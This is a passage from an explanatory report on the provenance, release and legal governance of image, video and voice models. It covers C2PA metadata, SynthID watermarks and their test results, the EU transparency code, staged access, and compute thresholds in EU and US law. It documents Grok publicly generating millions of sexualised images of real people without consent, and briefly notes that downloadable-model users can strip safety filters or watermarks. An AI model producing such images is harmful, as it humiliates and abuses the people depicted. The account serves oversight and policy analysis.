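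Most signed metadata follows C2PA, an open standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When an image generator makes a picture, it also writes a short record, called a manifest, which can include a statement that an AI model made the picture, the name of the company that ran the model and the time it was made. The manifest also contains a hash of the picture. The company signs the manifest with a secret key, and its software stores the signed manifest in the picture file with a certificate that identifies the company.

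To check the file, a program recomputes the hash, which won't match the original if anyone has changed the picture. It then checks the signature and whether a recognised authority issued the certificate. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, lists four possible results: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. "Valid" means the picture and signature match, and "trusted" means the certificate also passes its check. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record that refers to the earlier one, so the file keeps a history of its changes.

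Cameras can use the same standard for genuine photographs. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs pictures as it takes them, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*. A picture with a record isn't necessarily AI-made, so a checker has to read the record's contents. OpenAI's checker reports a detection only if the record lists OpenAI as the issuer and includes an AI-generation step.

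Files lose this metadata easily, often by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as causes. A screenshot is a new file made from what is on the screen, so it never contained the original's metadata.

### Hidden watermarks

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google's watermark works. It uses two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and changes its pixels very slightly, and the decoder looks for those changes. Google trains them together, and alters the pictures at random before the decoder sees them. In simplified form, training looks for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that minimise the average of

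ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

where *x* is a picture, *f*(*x*) the same picture with the mark, τ a random alteration such as cropping, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missing a mark, and the second penalises finding one that isn't there. The condition keeps the visible difference *d* below a small limit ε.

A stronger mark survives more handling but is easier to see. The mark can also carry a message, such as which company's model made the picture. Longer messages are harder to hide and recover. The version that Google offers to partners carries a 136-bit message. Some pictures, such as logos in one or two flat colours, leave so little room for a mark that a company may decide not to mark them.

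Google has described marking audio by converting the recording into a spectrogram (a picture of how its frequencies change over time), adding the mark there and converting the result back into sound. Software can mark audio, such as a voice model's reply, while the model is still producing it.

The decoder produces a score, and the company has to choose how high a score counts as a mark. Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing the score with those of *n* pictures known to have no mark. If *k* of them score at least as high as the new picture, then

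*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1)

If four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the picture being checked, *p* is 0.05%. If the company reports a mark only when *p* is 0.1% or less, at most one unmarked picture in 1,000 should cause a false alarm, as long as the comparison pictures resemble the ones people check. With *n* comparison pictures, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of one in a million needs about a million of them. A company can also have the tool decline to answer when the score is neither clearly high nor clearly low.

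### Why companies combine several marks

Metadata can include the model's name and the date, but it is often lost. A watermark usually holds less information but is more likely to survive. If a file has both, a screenshot of it may still carry the watermark, and the original can still contain the metadata.

Neither helps someone who doesn't check for it. A visible label can, but people can crop it out, and software has become good at erasing such labels. OpenAI also points out that a label helps only where people see it.

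A company can also keep an index of fingerprints of everything its models have made and search it for near matches. Unlike the hash in a C2PA record, these fingerprints stay similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture. This method works even if the picture has lost every mark, but false matches become more common as the index grows. At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, a year's index would hold about 208 billion images. If an unrelated picture had a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching any one of them, roughly 19% of unrelated pictures would match something in the index. The company would also have to keep data derived from its users' pictures.

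An index is more useful as a second check. If someone copied Google's watermark onto a real photograph to discredit it, the photograph would carry the mark but match nothing in the index.

### What companies do now

OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added Google's SynthID watermark to images made through ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and opened a public verification tool. On 31 July it extended SynthID to GPT-Live audio in ChatGPT Voice and the API. The verification tool now accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and developers can run the same checks from their own software.

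OpenAI's tool reports only OpenAI's own signals, even though Google also uses SynthID. If it finds nothing, the image may still come from another company's model, an older OpenAI model, or a current one whose mark can no longer be detected. OpenAI therefore tells developers not to treat such a result as proof that a person made the file. The developer version accepts at most 60 seconds of audio, so longer call recordings have to be cut first. A person who answers a fraudulent call also gets no warning from the mark unless a system checks the call for it.

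*Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google applies its SynthID watermark to all its AI-generated images, and had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026. People can check for the watermark in Google Search and the Gemini app. *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, also from Google, explains that Gemini combines the watermark check with its own reasoning. This reasoning could help when there is no watermark, but users may not be able to tell whether Gemini's answer is based on a detected watermark or a guess.

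Nvidia, Kakao and the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs have also adopted SynthID or plan to. Meta and Microsoft have developed and openly published their own watermarks. Meta also announced that it would follow C2PA and show the information on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, though TechSpot later described Instagram's support as still to come. Gowal and colleagues reported in October 2025 that Meta had no public tool for checking its watermarks.

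Stability AI, which makes downloadable image models, has used an older, openly available watermark that is less robust than newer ones. It is hard to find out how many people who run the models leave the watermark on.

### Testing whether a mark survives

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version for partners, against watermarks from other developers. They watermarked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 ordinary changes, such as compression, cropping, rotation, filters and added text. They set each detector to give false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the harshest versions of the changes. The table shows how many marks each detector found, using midpoints where the researchers gave a range.

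| Watermark | No change | Changes of random strength | Changes at their harshest | Harshest combinations of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O (Google) | 100% | 99.98% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Watermark Anything (Meta) | 100% | 90.6% | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| Video Seal 1.0 (Meta) | 99.98% | 88.8% | 76.8% | 31.2% |
| TrustMark-Q (Adobe) | 100% | 78.8% | 68.8% | 21.5% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 100% | 70.2% | 60.3% | 7.4% |

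All five did almost perfectly on untouched pictures, so a company that tests only fresh outputs learns very little. The last column, where InvisMark almost disappeared, is important because most pictures online have been changed several times.

Google designed the test and chose the changes, which presumably resemble those it trained SynthID to survive. Meta built Video Seal mainly for video. An independent test might find smaller differences. The test used ordinary photographs, so its results may be too optimistic for logos and line drawings. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 describes both of its marks but gives no detection rates, and neither does OpenAI's announcement of its audio mark.

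Recovering the hidden message is harder than detecting the mark. On pictures altered with random strength, SynthID-O's decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits of a message correctly only about 57% of the time. The true rate should be higher, because errors probably cluster in the most damaged pictures. Even so, a company that relies on the message to identify a model needs to build in some redundancy.

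A company should test its mark on its own outputs after changing them in the ways users do. Testers can send a picture through a messaging app, take a screenshot, crop it and post it, then check whether the mark is still detected. They should also photograph a screen, scan a print, and record speech played through a loudspeaker. GPT-Live audio also needs a test over a telephone line. The detection threshold has to stay the same throughout, because a public tool must check files without information about how they were changed. Gowal and colleagues criticise earlier studies for adjusting the threshold to each kind of change, which makes a mark look more robust than it is.

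The company can't improve a mark on pictures already in circulation, so every new detector still has to recognise the old marks. Keeping marked files from each earlier version and testing the new detector on them before an update would catch failures to recognise those marks.

Testers also need to find out what platforms do with the marks. They can post marked files from a test account, download them again and check whether each mark is still there. Then they should look at the post on an ordinary phone, because a platform may keep the metadata but never show it. For each platform, a company should report separately how often marks survive and how often the platform shows them.

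Some people will try to remove marks or forge them. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Outside red teamers should test both kinds of attack. Limiting how many files each person can check makes it harder for attackers to practice on a public detector.

### False alarms

A false alarm can damage a photojournalist's reputation or let a politician dismiss a genuine recording. As with GPT-4o's voice classifier, the rarer marked pictures are, the more often a "made by AI" verdict is wrong. If a share *s* of pictures carry the mark, the detector finds a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *a* of the rest, the share of verdicts that are wrong is

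*a*(1 − *s*) / [*a*(1 − *s*) + *ds*]

Suppose a platform checks a million pictures, every AI-made picture carries the mark, *d* is 99.7% and *a* is 0.1%.

| Pictures that are AI-made | Correctly flagged | Human-made pictures flagged | Verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,700 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9,970 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 997 | 999 | 50% |

A false-alarm rate of one in a million would reduce the 9% to about 0.01%. Google used a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to compare watermarks, and its public detector may well be stricter. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need to test about 3 million human-made pictures and get no false alarms.

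Checking for many companies' marks increases false alarms. If a platform ran 20 detectors, each with an independent 0.1% false-alarm rate, about 2% of human-made pictures would set off at least one. If 1% of all pictures were AI-made, about two thirds of the flagged pictures would be human-made. Detectors used together therefore need much stricter limits on false alarms than a detector used alone.

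A detector's result can also mislead people even when it is correct. OpenAI describes its tool as finding content "processed by" its products, which could include a real photograph that someone has only brightened in ChatGPT. Testers should include lightly edited photographs in their tests and ask ordinary people what they think the result means.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-made media so that software can detect it. On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary guide to meeting this duty, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026).

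For images, video and audio, companies that sign the Code must normally use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. They may add a fingerprint index but can't rely on one alone. The Code doesn't name C2PA, but C2PA is the only technology that fits its description of the metadata, according to IPTC (2026), a body that sets technical standards for news media. Signatories must also try to preserve metadata already in users' uploads, and must prohibit users from deliberately removing it.

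Companies must offer a free detector for every mark they use, and open it to the public if the public may see the content. If technically feasible, the detector must show whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else, which should make a verdict like Gemini's easier to interpret. Companies must delete uploaded files straight after the check. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very heavy use of an expensive detector, but not fact-checkers, researchers or the authorities.

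Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make this easier, for example by adding readable information to the file about which detector to use, or by running a shared detector.

Signatories must test their marks before release and regularly afterwards, where possible on material they did not use in development. The tests must include other content as well as the signatories' own, to reveal false alarms. They must also cover compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, re-recording and deliberate attacks.

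The Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate, and companies can use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A company could therefore design a fairly easy test and pass it. Regulators can ask for the documentation, but signatories have no clear duty to publish their results. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works with video, asked for stronger rules on public reporting, privacy and open-weight models when the Code was still a draft. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, and a review would be a good time to add limits for detection and false-alarm rates.

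By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers (European Commission, 2026). They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs, ByteDance and Alibaba are not on the list. They may still mark their outputs, as ElevenLabs plans to do with SynthID. The legal duty also applies to companies that haven't signed, but they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

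### Models that leave no mark

The main objection to marking is that it works only when companies cooperate. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that OpenAI's measures do nothing about pictures made with other tools. Someone planning a fraud can choose a downloadable model and run it without a watermark. As marks become common, people may also assume that unmarked pictures are real.

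Suppose 20% of the pictures on a platform are AI-made and half of those still carry a mark that the platform can detect. Ignoring detector errors, anyone who assumed that a picture without a detectable mark was real would be wrong about one time in nine, and probably more often for pictures meant to deceive.

European law only partly closes this gap. According to the law firm Reed Smith's (2026) account of the Commission's guidelines, a complete open-source system has to mark its outputs, but an open-source model published on its own can fall outside the duty. An early draft of the Code would have imposed firm duties on signatories that supply models. The final version only encourages them to mark outputs at the level of the model, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). Developers can do this by training the model to watermark everything it makes. This would mark the outputs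 of people who use the model unmodified, but a skilled user who has the weights can change them to remove the watermark.

Supporters of marking can reply that most people use the large services because they are convenient, and that most misleading pictures probably come from people who repost without checking. Marks can help in those cases even if they never stop a professional fraudster. That seems right, and it is reason enough to mark everything, since marking costs little. But marking can't replace the filters and consent checks that stop harmful images from being made, because a fake sexual picture of a real woman harms her even when it is labeled.

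Cameras can sign genuine photographs as they are taken, so a news agency can prove where a picture came from without having to detect every fake. It will take years for most cameras to support this, and until then a missing signature is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake.

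## Choosing who gets access and responding to failures

Labels and filters can't prevent every harm, so a company also has to decide who may use a model and what it will do if the safeguards fail. It can reverse most, but not all, of these decisions.

### From no release to downloadable weights

The table goes from the narrowest access to the widest, with the evidence that would reasonably justify each step.

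| Access | Evidence to have first | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| No release | None | Yes |
| Trusted testers | Early safety tests, and agreements on what testers may do with outputs | Yes, by closing their accounts |
| Invited users | Tests of the whole system, and a reporting channel that works | Mostly |
| General release with some features held back | Failed attempts to reach the missing features by another route | Mostly |
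| General release with limits by age or identity | Measured error rates for the age or identity check | Mostly |
| Developer access | Tests without the app's own controls, and with other companies' models attached | Partly, because customers build products on it |
| Downloadable weights | Tests with no filters and after retraining, and a comparison with models that people can already download | No |

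Even in the rows marked "mostly," users keep what they made and may have posted it. If the weights are downloadable, the company also can no longer stop new harmful outputs.

An invited launch is good at revealing common failures but not rare ones. If 10,000 invited users make 20 pictures each, a failure that happens once in 100,000 pictures will occur about twice, and someone still has to notice it. At 4 billion pictures a week, the same failure would occur 40,000 times a week. A first month with few reported failures is therefore a reason to widen access, but not to reduce monitoring.

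### Three restrained launches

When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024, the speech synthesiser could copy a voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI withheld it from general release and gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-made. Other companies were already selling voice cloning, so the restriction probably stopped few fraudsters, but it let OpenAI learn about useful applications without adding another easy source of fakes.

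Sora 2 opened more widely, by invitation, on 30 September 2025. OpenAI restricted all video uploads and uploads of photographs that showed realistic people. It also blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through "cameo", a feature for adding their own likeness and controlling its use. It applied stricter filters to users who might be under 18 and to uploads that seemed to show a minor.

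According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), by 23 March 2026 users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI watermarked these videos when users shared them and filtered them more strictly than cameos, which it had renamed "characters". It still tried to block depictions of public figures who hadn't opted in.

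After this change, the person in the video no longer had to give consent themselves. The uploader only had to make a promise, which a man faking a video of his ex-girlfriend would readily make. Stricter filters help if the video is sexual or violent, but an ordinary-looking video can still humiliate someone. People could see and delete any video that used their character, even another user's draft, but OpenAI describes no such control for people in uploaded photographs. OpenAI gave no test results to support the change, and it closed Sora five weeks later.

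Google held back one feature of Gemini Omni Flash, the ability to change what people say in an existing video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the model card from May, restricts this "for now" while the company works out how to offer it responsibly. This restriction is sensible because an edited speech keeps the real person, room and occasion, which makes the fake more believable. Testers should check that users can't get the same result indirectly, for example by asking for a translation that changes the meaning. Google didn't say what evidence would end the restriction. Writing that down before launch would make it harder to drop the restriction later just because a competitor had.

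### What happened with Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on X, the social network xAI owns. Users can mention the account in a reply, and its answer appears publicly in the same conversation. During December 2025 users increasingly asked it to undress people in photographs, and an image-editing feature launched on 29 December. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the altered picture would appear under her post.

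Grok posted far more images after Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. It had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Several groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. Bouchaud studied a sample for AI Forensics, a European non-profit, in *Grok Unleashed* (2026). Conger and colleagues made their own estimate and reported another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a one-day count by Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher.

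| Estimate | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, collected without a content filter | A Google model classified them, and a person checked 100 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| New York Times, 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | Two AI models classified them, and people checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
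| CCDH, 29 December to 8 January | A random 20,000 | AI-assisted classification | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Oh, 24 hours in early January | One day of posts | Not described | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |

CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and extrapolated that rate to the full set of about 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a random sample that large, the sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way. CCDH's definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate much more, because it includes people in swimwear. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

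None of these methods could show how many people had agreed to the pictures, and some women might have asked for bikini pictures of themselves. But Bouchaud found that 95% of all messages mentioning Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. Most of the requests were probably about somebody else's photograph. The three estimates agree fairly well, at about 11,000 sexualised images an hour for CCDH, 8,000 for the Times and 6,700 for Oh.

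On 8 January, X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but paying for an account doesn't show that the person in the photograph has consented. Verified users, who could still create images after the change, had made 22% of them before it, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports X's 14 January announcement that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. The change partly worked, as AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%. But the account still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the new limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website. AI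 Forensics also examined 2,000 conversations from the standalone service, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity.

X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. Of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still public on 15 January. Some of the images X had removed could still be opened at their direct web addresses, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

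Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok by 12 January. A national block stops all harmless uses too, but these blocks took effect before X announced its wider restrictions and long before any regulator could finish an investigation.

The problem continued on a smaller scale. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

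### The investigations so far

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January but decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. The Online Safety Act covers search engines, pornography providers and services where users interact with each other, so Ofcom could investigate Grok on X but not illegal images made in the standalone app, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom staff then tested X and Grok from their own accounts in February and March, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

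In the latest update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), dated 14 October, Ofcom said it had identified that some users without an age check could reach pornography on X, under specific conditions unrelated to the Grok reports. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had not yet made any findings in the case, and promised another update this year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

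The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X assessed Grok before adding it to the platform, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, called it a test of whether Europe enforces the rules it already has. The EU has meanwhile banned AI "nudification" tools.

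French authorities and California's attorney general also opened investigations in January. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that data protection regulators in Ireland and Britain are examining whether the companies had any lawful basis for processing people's photographs this way. Their approach could reach further than Ofcom's because data protection law applies whether or not a picture appears on a social network.

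Some of the people shown in the images have gone to court. Jess Asato, a British MP, wants an order requiring xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). A survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that Grok used photographs of her to produce new illegal images. Musk has denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*).

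### The checks that were missing

Before launch, xAI either missed an obvious failure or found it and didn't act on it. AI Forensics points out that simple requests worked, so users didn't have to trick the system. A few dozen plain requests to change the clothes in volunteers' photographs, the sort of test described earlier for image editors, would have exposed the problem. xAI also had a warning, because it had offered a "spicy" mode with full nudity on Grok's website since August 2025.

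The form of release needed its own assessment because on X a user could make an abusive picture and publish it to the victim and her followers in a single step. In a private app, the user has to save the picture and then post it. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could hardly have tested the feature properly, let alone monitored it over the New Year holiday.

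xAI could also have started with a few thousand users, or let people edit only their own pictures. Either limit would have greatly reduced the harm while the company learned how people used the feature.

The first restriction after launch came too late. Eleven days earlier, on 28 December, the Grok account had posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls. A chatbot's post doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew, but on 3 January Musk warned users about making illegal content with Grok. Routine checks of randomly chosen outputs would have revealed the problem. If 53% of outputs show people in minimal clothing, a reviewer who looks at ten random pictures has a better than 99.9% chance of seeing at least one.

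Outside researchers found the problem within days, but they depend on access to the platform. Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch says that X blocked the group's work on sexualised images (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*).

### Monitoring and switching a feature off

User reports are often the fastest warning, but they work only if someone affected sees the output. The women on X saw the pictures because Grok posted them publicly, but a woman whose colleague makes a fake of her in a private app may never find out. The reporting form should also accept reports from people without an account, since the person in the photograph may not be a customer.

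Companies need to sample outputs and run extra checks on suspicious requests. Reviewers who find possible child sexual abuse material need a legal procedure for reporting it without making more copies.

Penalizing accounts is useful against people who repeatedly abuse a service. For Sora, OpenAI combined automated detection with human review, told users about penalties and let them respond. But when thousands of people misuse a feature, bans can't fix the problem, and the company has to change or stop the feature. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, for example, came from about 8,500 accounts.

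A threshold set in advance makes that decision easier. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 random edited pictures a day and normally find about three sexualised pictures of real people, or one in 1,000. If the rule is to switch off edits of people when reviewers find ten or more in a day, chance alone would trigger it about once every two and a half years. If the true rate rose to one in 200, the rule would have about a 93% chance of triggering on the first day. Sexual images of children need a much stricter rule. One confirmed image should start an immediate investigation, and a method that repeatedly produces such images should be enough to stop the feature.

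Engineers are more willing to use a shutoff switch if it disables only some uses of a model. If they can turn off edits of people while leaving edits of landscapes and logos available, a false alarm inconveniences some users instead of causing a full outage. The switch has to cover every product that uses the model, so the company should rehearse the shutoff in the app, on the website and in the API, and time how long it takes.

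The person on duty should be able to switch the feature off without asking the team that launched it, because a mistaken pause can be reversed the next day but a picture can't be recalled once it has spread. Turning the feature back on should take longer and require both evidence that the fix works and approval from someone outside the product team. These rules are hardest to follow when the owner is promoting the feature, as Musk was. Staff can't realistically overrule an owner, but a written threshold would at least leave a record that someone had chosen to ignore it.

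### Models that anyone can download

All of these controls require users to reach the model through a company's service, so they don't work on an image, video or voice model that someone has downloaded. The filter is usually a separate program. When Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, its standard software included one, but users could disable it by changing a line or two of code. Users can also train the model further on a few dozen photographs of one person, then share the resulting small file so that others can make pictures of that person too.

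Taking a model down after release does very little. In September 2025 Microsoft removed the code for VibeVoice, a speech model it had released weeks earlier, after finding that people were using it in unintended ways, but copies stayed online.

Developers therefore have to build their safeguards into the weights. The usual method is to leave sexual images out of the training data, which Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022. Users complained, and the company loosened the filter in the next version a few weeks later. Filtering makes a model less capable of producing this material, but further training may undo it, as with Evo 2. Some developers keep their best model on their own servers and release a weaker one. Licences can forbid abuse, which helps in court if someone can identify the user.

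Hosting sites can make harmful versions harder to find. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models designed to depict real people in May 2025 while under pressure from payment companies. Hugging Face lets developers require users to log in and accept conditions before downloading. These measures probably deter casual users, but people can repost the files on sites without such rules.

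There is still a good case for open release. The arguments about outside checking, adaptation and private data apply here as they do to biological models. Artists whose work includes nudity can also use a downloadable model without being blocked by a company's filter. People who relied on Sora lost access when OpenAI closed the service, which can't happen with a model on their own computers.

The Grok case gives supporters of openness another argument. Downloadable image models had existed for more than three years, yet the largest known burst of this kind of abuse came from a service whose owner could have stopped it at any time. For comparison, Conger and colleagues report that one of the largest forums for fake images of real people had 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. Ease of use and a ready audience seem to matter a lot. But nobody can count the pictures people make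 privately, so the comparison makes downloadable models look safer than they are.

As with biological models, the most useful question before releasing weights is what the new model can do that available models can't. The developer should test it without filters, then retrain a copy on lawful adult material to see how quickly any missing abilities return. If the model is no better at copying faces or voices than models people can already download, withholding it protects almost nobody. If it can convincingly clone a voice from a few seconds of telephone audio and no other downloadable model can, the developer should keep it on its own servers, at least until others can do the same.

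## Which laws apply to which models

Several laws already limit some of a company's choices about non-chat models. Some cover models that are very large or can do many different things, and mostly require documents and assessments of severe risks. Others cover harmful outputs and uses, such as sexual images made without consent, and apply to models of any size. An image generator can fall under both kinds of law, while a protein model may fall under neither.

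### The EU tests of size and generality

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that ability is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model probably counts if it was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

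As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a small piece of text, sound or image that the model learns from. A model with a billion parameters would therefore need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ operations.

The Commission chose these outputs because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers image and video generators narrower but still flexible enough to count. A model that meets the test is exempt if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models that only read text aloud, transcribe speech, make music or repair damaged pictures. A smaller model can count if it is unusually general.

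Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models can skip most of the documentation. None of these duties requires providers to test whether their models make harmful pictures.

The EU's AI Act requires safety testing only for models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models that are as capable as the most advanced ones. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but may argue that its model poses no such risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious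 incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties also apply to open-source models.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

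### The American state thresholds

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which must be general in their output and take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Applies from |
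|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ | Generates language, or images or video from text | 2 August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵, or designation | Must be a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | General output; most duties need revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
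| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027 |

New York originally based its test partly on how much a developer spent on computing, but lawmakers replaced that with the revenue test before the law took effect. The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

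These laws address a much narrower set of harms than testers of non-chat models usually look for. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model escaping control. SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, while Grok was producing large numbers of sexualised images. Even millions of those images would not have counted as a "critical safety incident" that xAI had to report.

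### Four cases

Suppose a company trains an image generator with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, which is six times the EU's general-purpose threshold but 6% of its systemic-risk threshold and 0.6% of California's threshold. The company has to publish a summary of its training data, but none of the size-based laws requires it to test the model's images. The developers of some well-known generators probably don't even have to publish the summary. Stability AI reported about 5 × 10²² operations for the largest version of Stable Diffusion 3, half the EU's general-purpose threshold.

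The duties that apply to an image generator can change if the company builds it on a frontier chat model, because the EU counts training compute cumulatively. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders usually can't tell which duties apply to a particular generator.

Training a voice-cloning model with 500 million parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1% of the lowest threshold. A version trained with a thousand times as much compute would nominally meet the EU's test, but would still be exempt if it could only read text aloud. The size-based laws therefore don't apply to voice cloning as such, however convincing the clones are.

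A large protein model can fall outside both the EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's law. Training the biggest version of ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the EU's general-purpose threshold, but the model generates proteins rather than language, images or video. It also used only about 1% of the compute needed for California's law to apply. GPT-Rosalind answers questions in words, so it probably counts as a general-purpose model in the EU.

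President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have covered ESM3, because it set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the state laws above has a similar threshold.

Suppose a company trains a chat model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses another 10²⁴ to make it speak. The speaking model is above every threshold. California requires the company to publish a report that lists the kinds of output the model supports before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. But the company could meet its duties on catastrophic risk without checking whether the model can imitate a real person's voice.

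The result is different if another company adds the voice. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here, a third is 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times what adding the voice takes. If a company instead trains a small, separate voice model that passes hard questions to the chat model, the voice model may fall below the thresholds even though the chat model is above them.

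### The EU ban on sexual images made without consent

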